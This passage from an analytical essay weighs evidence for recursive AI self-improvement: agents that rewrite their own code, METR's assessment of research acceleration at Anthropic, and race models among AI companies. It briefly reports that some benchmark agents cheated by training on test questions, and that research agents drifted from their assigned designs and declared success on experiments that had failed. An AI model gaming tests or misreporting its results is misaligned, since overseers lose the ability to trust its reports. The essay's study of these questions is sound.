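The experiment on compute would be expensive, because a company would have to deprive some of its own teams of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most said that doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, a sudden abundance of AI researchers would probably not help much either.

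## AI systems that do AI research or modify themselves

Researchers have publicly demonstrated small versions of the self-improvement loop, including systems that improve the programs used to train AI, agents that rewrite their own software, and a model that edits its own weights. They reported some improvement in nearly all of these experiments, but for the loop to sustain itself, the improved system must also be better at making the next improvement.

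A coding agent that fixes more bugs after rewriting itself has become better at fixing bugs, but it may not have become better at making improvements like that rewrite. Testing this requires giving the old and new agents the same program to improve, on the same budget, and comparing the results, which researchers have rarely done.

### Programs that train and run AI

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a population of programs. A computer scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler system in which an agent repeatedly edits one training program and keeps each edit that improves its score. Both systems need a score, and Trehan and Chopra (2026) note in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that a human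 expert has to define AlphaEvolve's in advance.

Such systems can make AI cheaper to train, but their successful edits don't change the model that proposes them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that people still design most of the search procedure by hand. The system gets better at improving AI only if a developer uses the savings to train a better model and then uses that model to run the search, a process that takes months.

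### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, called a harness. The harness stores notes and controls what the model reads and what the agent tries next. Rewriting the harness doesn't require a training run, so it is the easiest part of an AI system to revise repeatedly in a fast loop.

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI built AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another that does AI research. The research agent works within a fixed budget on tasks such as training a model, and receives a grade based on data it has not seen. The second agent reads the research agent's code and grades and proposes a rewrite, which the system keeps only if the grade goes up. In eight days the second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent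 that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One repeat run produced only two successful rewrites, and another produced four.

The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that were not used for grading, including one on weather forecasting. Many of the changes were routine and sensible. The original agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final one used short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The final agent also switched to a different strategy when it got stuck.

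However, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" of how well an improved agent could rewrite itself. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and ran another 50 steps of rewriting six times. A copy of that agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the engineers' agent did it in the other three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the copy and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs with the copy came close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck.

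Both averages are also very close to the original run's 0.778. Perhaps the tasks, or the model inside the agent, kept grades from going much higher. If so, final grades could not distinguish a good improver from a mediocre one, and speed would be the better measure. An agent that really improved its successors twice as fast would be important evidence for a self-sustaining loop. Srikanth and colleagues considered the extra runs too expensive.

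Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid most of that expense. In their system, ELITE, a model writes seven improvements to an agent's code, reads the seven new programs and combines the parts that fit together. A computer checks that the new agent runs properly, but nobody tests how well it performs until the end. The paper compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, earlier systems that test new versions on real tasks as they go. All three used the same model and started from the same agent. The target test was 60 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, and the second test was SWE-bench Verified, which none of the systems had used.

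| System | Task runs used to choose between versions | Hours | Cost | Target test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | | | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 16 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| ELITE | 0 | 5 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% |

The two older systems did slightly better on the 60 tasks they had practised on but hardly improved on the others, so much of their gain was probably specific to the practised tasks. The contrast was weaker with a different model. Both older systems then gained six points on the second test, and ELITE gained nearly nine.

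In the one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, ten rounds produced five accepted versions, and most of the gain came from the first. It raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, while the other four together added only five points, with two drops along the way. The slowdown suggests that the loop was running out of easy improvements, but a score that can't exceed 100% would flatten anyway. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, improved more evenly, from 71.7% to 73.3% with its first accepted version, 80% with its third and 83.3% with its sixth. All these scores measure how well each version repairs software, not whether later versions were better at improving agents.

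### Models that train models or edit weights

Changing a model's weights normally means training it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can train a model without help. Each agent had a small pretrained model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test, using any training method it chose.

The four pretrained models averaged 7.5% across seven tests. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised that to 23.2%. The models' developers had reached 51.1% with far more compute. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt gave 18.1% without any training. The agents did much better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling other software correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own trained version. However, Google had been building a general assistant, while the agent was training for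 only that test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already trained.

PostTrainBench covers a single round of training, and a model with four billion weights that has learned to call software could hardly take over the agent's job. But the benchmark does show that better models are better at training other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%; Opus 4.5, from two months later, scored 17.1%; and Opus 4.6, released after that, scored 23.2%. This ability is one part of the self-improvement loop, but a company's staff still produce each new Claude. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to improve the ability directly, by training models on post-training tasks, though such a model would have to train its own successor to complete the loop.

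In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights itself. They blocked every training algorithm, so the model had to work out an edit by reasoning and write code to make it. It had access to its weights, its own graded answers to maths problems and a limited number of trial runs. In the best of eight sessions, the edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to about 64%.

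The edit changed one setting throughout the network, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Fixing this failure is useful, but the edit probably didn't make the model better at math, and a developer can get this kind of gain only once.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. In five sessions the model chose to make no change, and accuracy rose with each of the three edits it submitted. But every session began from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and three unrelated edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. Fan and colleagues did not have an edited model edit itself again, which they leave to future work.

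The comparison of model sizes is more informative. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The largest version compared its internal signals on finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that failed its tests. So the more capable model was better at making improvements, as in PostTrainBench, but its greater capability came from its developers, not from its own edits.

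### Whole research projects

Research involves choosing a question and interpreting the results as well as improving a score. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, attempts the whole process, from proposing ideas and running experiments to writing the paper. According to Chan and colleagues, one paper from such a pipeline passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's standard for acceptance is lower than that of the conference itself.

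Trehan and Chopra tried something similar with very little custom software. Their agents used models from 2025 and worked from more than 135 published papers. Four ideas reached the experiment stage, and three of them failed. In one case the agent was supposed to combine two published methods for planning ahead. When the training run hit a usage limit after 1% of its steps, the agent replaced the design with a simpler, more familiar one that no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. Their agents also ignored instructions and used outdated software they had seen in their own training, lost track of earlier decisions, and declared success when an experiment had plainly failed.

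The fourth project, on a method for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, produced a paper showing why the method fails. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that requires AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. People had approved the plans, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the paper's claims. Newer models would surely get further, although Epoch AI found in November 2026 that even the latest ones tend to stick with their first attempts.

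Neither project made the pipeline better at research. A paper about chatbot safeguards doesn't improve the agents that wrote it, and even a paper about better agents would do so only if somebody rebuilt the pipeline using its findings. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing studies have not yet turned progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

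### What it costs to check a change

An agent can write a new version of itself quickly, but checking whether that version is better requires running it on many tasks. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview in Chinese, cites a paper called *RSI Tax* in which checking took 75% to 94% of the total cost. At those rates, an AI that came up with changes for free would fit only 7% to 34% more rounds into the same budget. It would gain more from having better ideas, because it would waste fewer tests on changes that fail. In the main AIDE² run, 92 of the 99 proposals failed.

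Gains also become harder to verify as they shrink. Results vary from run to run, and the random error in an average of n runs is proportional to 1/√n, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. With too few tests, one lucky result can lead the system to adopt a worse agent, which every later version then builds on. Comparing two improvers takes far more computation still. Each data point in the ignition test was a complete run of 50 rewrites, with every working rewrite tested on the full set of tasks.

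ELITE shows that a loop can skip many of these tests and still make progress, at least for a few rounds, but it can't skip all checking. When Ren and colleagues removed the simple checks that each new version runs properly, the final agent scored 59.4% on the target test, slightly below the starting agent's 60%, and did much worse on the second test. Code is also unusually easy to inspect, whereas a change to how a large model is trained may look sound but need an expensive experiment to show whether it helps.

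### METR's time horizon

The experiments above use different tasks, so their scores can't show how quickly AI is getting better at research. The usual measure for that is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks: the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes half the time. METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

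probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 16 hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but only 25% of 48-hour ones. An employer who needed reliable work would therefore care more about the four hours than the 16.

The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to determine the upper end of the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but only to 31, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. For the stronger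 models released since February, a long horizon may show little more than that the tasks are too easy for them. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, do AI research projects that take months, far longer than METR can measure well.

The time horizon also leaves out most kinds of work. The original tasks all came from software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that AI's abilities vary greatly across kinds of task. Even within AI research, completing longer tasks is only indirect evidence that a model can improve its successor, because a long task may produce nothing that helps build a better model. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thinks METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive, but not whether an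 AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

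## Whether AI is speeding up progress inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them, so the best evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from the companies themselves. Their figures measure three things that people often confuse: how much of the work AI does, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster the models improve. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code and its researchers work twice as fast as before. On simple assumptions, the company's models would improve only about 1.2 times as fast, because new ideas need experiments as well as researchers, and much of the progress comes from training on more chips.

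### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but researchers do much besides writing code. Anthropic also estimates how much of its total AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

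Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so many trivial tasks can't dominate the total. However, the index relies partly on Claude's ratings, and Epoch AI found in its office tests that models tend to overrate their own work. Extrapolating the index is also risky. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extended the trend and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, but people have probably handed over the easiest first.

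In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed tasks from researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of them.

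These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what agents are good at. Researchers who trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs trained models).

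People still supplied most of the direction. Up to August, very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote for researchers was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. That may be changing. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

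Google's statements are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, The News International reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

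Both could be true if AI's help is mostly making up for research getting harder, as Ramez Naam suggests. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely, to mean any help AI gives its developers.

### How much faster researchers work

The simplest measures count activity. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. But these totals include agents' work whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more compute to run them on. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

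A survey question gives a better idea of how much the agents help. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, which makes it easier to overstate the agents' value.

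Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the company's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In the spring, Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain.

Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet they believed it was making them faster. Models are much better now, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

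Repeating the trial has been difficult. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the new data probably understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It is also hard to measure how long each task took when a developer runs several agents at once.

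Surveys are easier to run but are usually not done carefully enough. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

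### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace of progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

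Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also analysed the same data in other ways, such as with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

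Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. A lasting change looks more plausible when unreleased models are included, which METR dated by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them. Anthropic's earlier estimates, in the documents it publishes with each new model, were at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

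METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

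Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, but the redactions also help Anthropic protect its trade secrets. Publishing the evidence might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety.

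### Other reasons for a faster index

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks, which developers can most easily train on. Progress on these tasks could double in speed while the judgement needed for open-ended research improved no faster than before. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks. METR's own tests of released models have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

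When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the measured acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the lower estimate could be misleading. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

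One good idea can also raise the pace without any help from AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. When people came up with this method, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in late 2025, since METR thinks factors other than help from AI mattered most then. A slow stretch at Anthropic before that could also make the later increase look larger than it is.

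The case for a real acceleration is still stronger than the case against. Every version of METR's analysis gave a figure above 1, although 1.1 is too close to 1 to mean much. METR also based its judgement partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, and it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration has much weaker support, since METR calls it a guess and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

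### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers how much faster from METR's estimate. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts.

Her first step separates algorithms from chips. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Since training compute has not sped up, better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth, and the overall pace rises by a factor G, then the pace of algorithmic progress must rise by

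m = (G − (1 − s)) / s

If G = 2, m is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra suggests a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step treats research labour and experimental compute as separate inputs. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI adds only labour, it has to multiply labour by m² to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of m. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

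Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI would need to speed researchers up about tenfold, as if each one lived through ten days for every calendar day. Giving every researcher a team of ten would achieve much less, because people in teams have to wait for and consult one another.

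Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement doesn't mean much. The table applies her first two steps to other values of the overall pace, with algorithms accounting for between half and two-thirds of the old growth.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Where the value comes from | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' speed-up |
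|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative analysis | 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.8 | A doubled pace, counting only AI's 80% | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 5 to 7 times |
| 2 | METR's main conclusion | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 | Top of the range that would not surprise METR | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

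Giving labour and compute equal weight is also a guess. In their study of OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one-third. With that weight, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would take 8 to 27 times as much labour. If labour had a weight of two-thirds, 3 to 5 times as much would be enough.

Labour might also be a poor substitute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them were one half, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and algorithmic progress would probably not speed up by the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra's first step requires. So if AI has doubled the pace of progress, either experimental compute is a weaker bottleneck than this elasticity implies, or AI is also helping researchers get more out of each experiment.

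### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra writes in the subtitle of her post that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Better models would speed up researchers, who would then build still better models sooner. Mowshowitz also thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

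How much progress the next year would bring depends on how quickly the pace rises. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. If that pace holds, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles again over those 12 months, they will bring 2.9 years' worth. The figure is 4.3 if the pace doubles every six months and 10.8 if it doubles every three. METR's estimate compares the average pace over the past year with the average before it, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic's pace is rising, if at all. Nobody knows how much progress superintelligence would take, either. If it needs three more years of progress at the old pace, one doubling over the next 12 months would almost be enough to support Cotra's conclusion, but if it needs twenty, even the fastest of these cases would fall well short.

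Cotra's own arithmetic also suggests that compounding gets harder. For the overall pace to reach four times the old one, with compute still growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to run 5.5 to 7 times as fast. That would require researchers to be 30 to 49 times faster, compared with 6 to 9 times for a doubled pace. Doubling the pace again therefore takes about five times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI could perhaps supply that much if it no longer had to wait for people, who limit how much faster the work can go as long as they choose the experiments and check the results.

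*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The public evidence can't rule out Cotra's extrapolation, but it gives little support for so short a timescale.

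### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly the automation of AI research rather than more compute or other inputs.

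Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

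METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, goes further and thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

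The policy's wording partly supports each side. It compares the current pace with the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained, whereas METR's 1.9 is relative to the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace for a time before AI contributed much, the relevant figure could be well below 1.9. But it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling, and AI need only be a plausible cause. Requiring proof of either would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

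Crossing the threshold would not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could double the pace of progress once and never raise it again. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a self-sustaining loop requires each extra index point to make research about 15% more productive. But METR pointed out in May that a substantial acceleration could add to the danger even before AI fully automates research. One problem is that outside checks can fall behind. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

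## Whether this course is inevitable

Someone who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable could mean that superhuman AI is possible, that automating AI research would set off an explosion, or that people will build such AI whatever anyone decides. Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others.

Few people in this debate deny that superhuman AI is possible. AI already beats the best experts in some narrow fields, and no known law of physics makes human intelligence the maximum. But that doesn't make it inevitable. Scientists have cloned monkeys, so they could probably clone a person, yet there is no confirmed case of anyone doing so.

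Human-level AI could also arrive without an explosion. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about existential risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Two people could agree on when human-level AI will arrive, yet one might answer two years and the other a hundred.

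Even if automating AI research were certain to cause an intelligence explosion, people could decide not to automate it. Strong evidence that an explosion would follow might make one less likely, because governments and companies would have a better reason to stop.

### The case that somebody will build it

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed a "technological completion conjecture". He suggested that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Only one group has to succeed in developing a given capability, and there is no deadline. If somebody had a 5% chance of building superintelligence each year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

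However, the conjecture includes no timeline. It is consistent with building superintelligence in 2028 or only after spending 80 years learning to control AI. Bostrom concluded that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones.

Competition is a more specific reason to expect haste. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

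If there are two teams and each knows the other's skill, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in skill and s cannot exceed 1. If the leader were any more careful, its rival would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, safety doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. So can giving teams better information about one another's skill, since a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

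The teams in the model choose how carefully to build the AI but can't choose not to build it, so somebody always builds it. The model therefore can't show that anyone has to race, although it explains why a race is dangerous.

### When holding back pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race to automate AI research or hold back. The values in the table are invented, and the first number in each cell is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets.

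| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can enjoy the prize. Suppose the winner would run a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, so that racing alone is worth only 2.

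| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by making the same choice as B. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore hold back only if p is above one half.

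Verification helps in both games. Suppose that if one company races secretly, the other finds out with probability d, early enough to start racing too, and both end up with 1. In the first game, cheating on a partner who holds back is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. That is less than the 3 from holding back too if d is above one third, so inspectors who catch a bit more than a third of cheats in time can make restraint stable. In the second game, a company that holds back is less likely to be left behind, so it can hold back with less confidence that the other will. With d at one half, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will.

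If AI progress speeds up, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, because a head start of a few months is then worth years of progress at today's pace. An agreement is also harder to keep when more developers take part. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

Nobody knows which of the two games the companies are playing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The pressure they describe fits both games, since nobody gains by holding back alone in either. The games differ in whether companies that trusted one another would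 keep an agreement without inspections.

It is hard to decide what the inspectors should look for. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher at a frontier company predicted that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant said that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A ban on AI that improves AI might cover a routine change that makes code run faster, while a limit on one benchmark score would miss a model that is dangerous in another way.

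Anthropic has suggested arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Research projects are harder to count than missiles, but AI research needs chips, which inspectors could count.

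### Technologies that people held back

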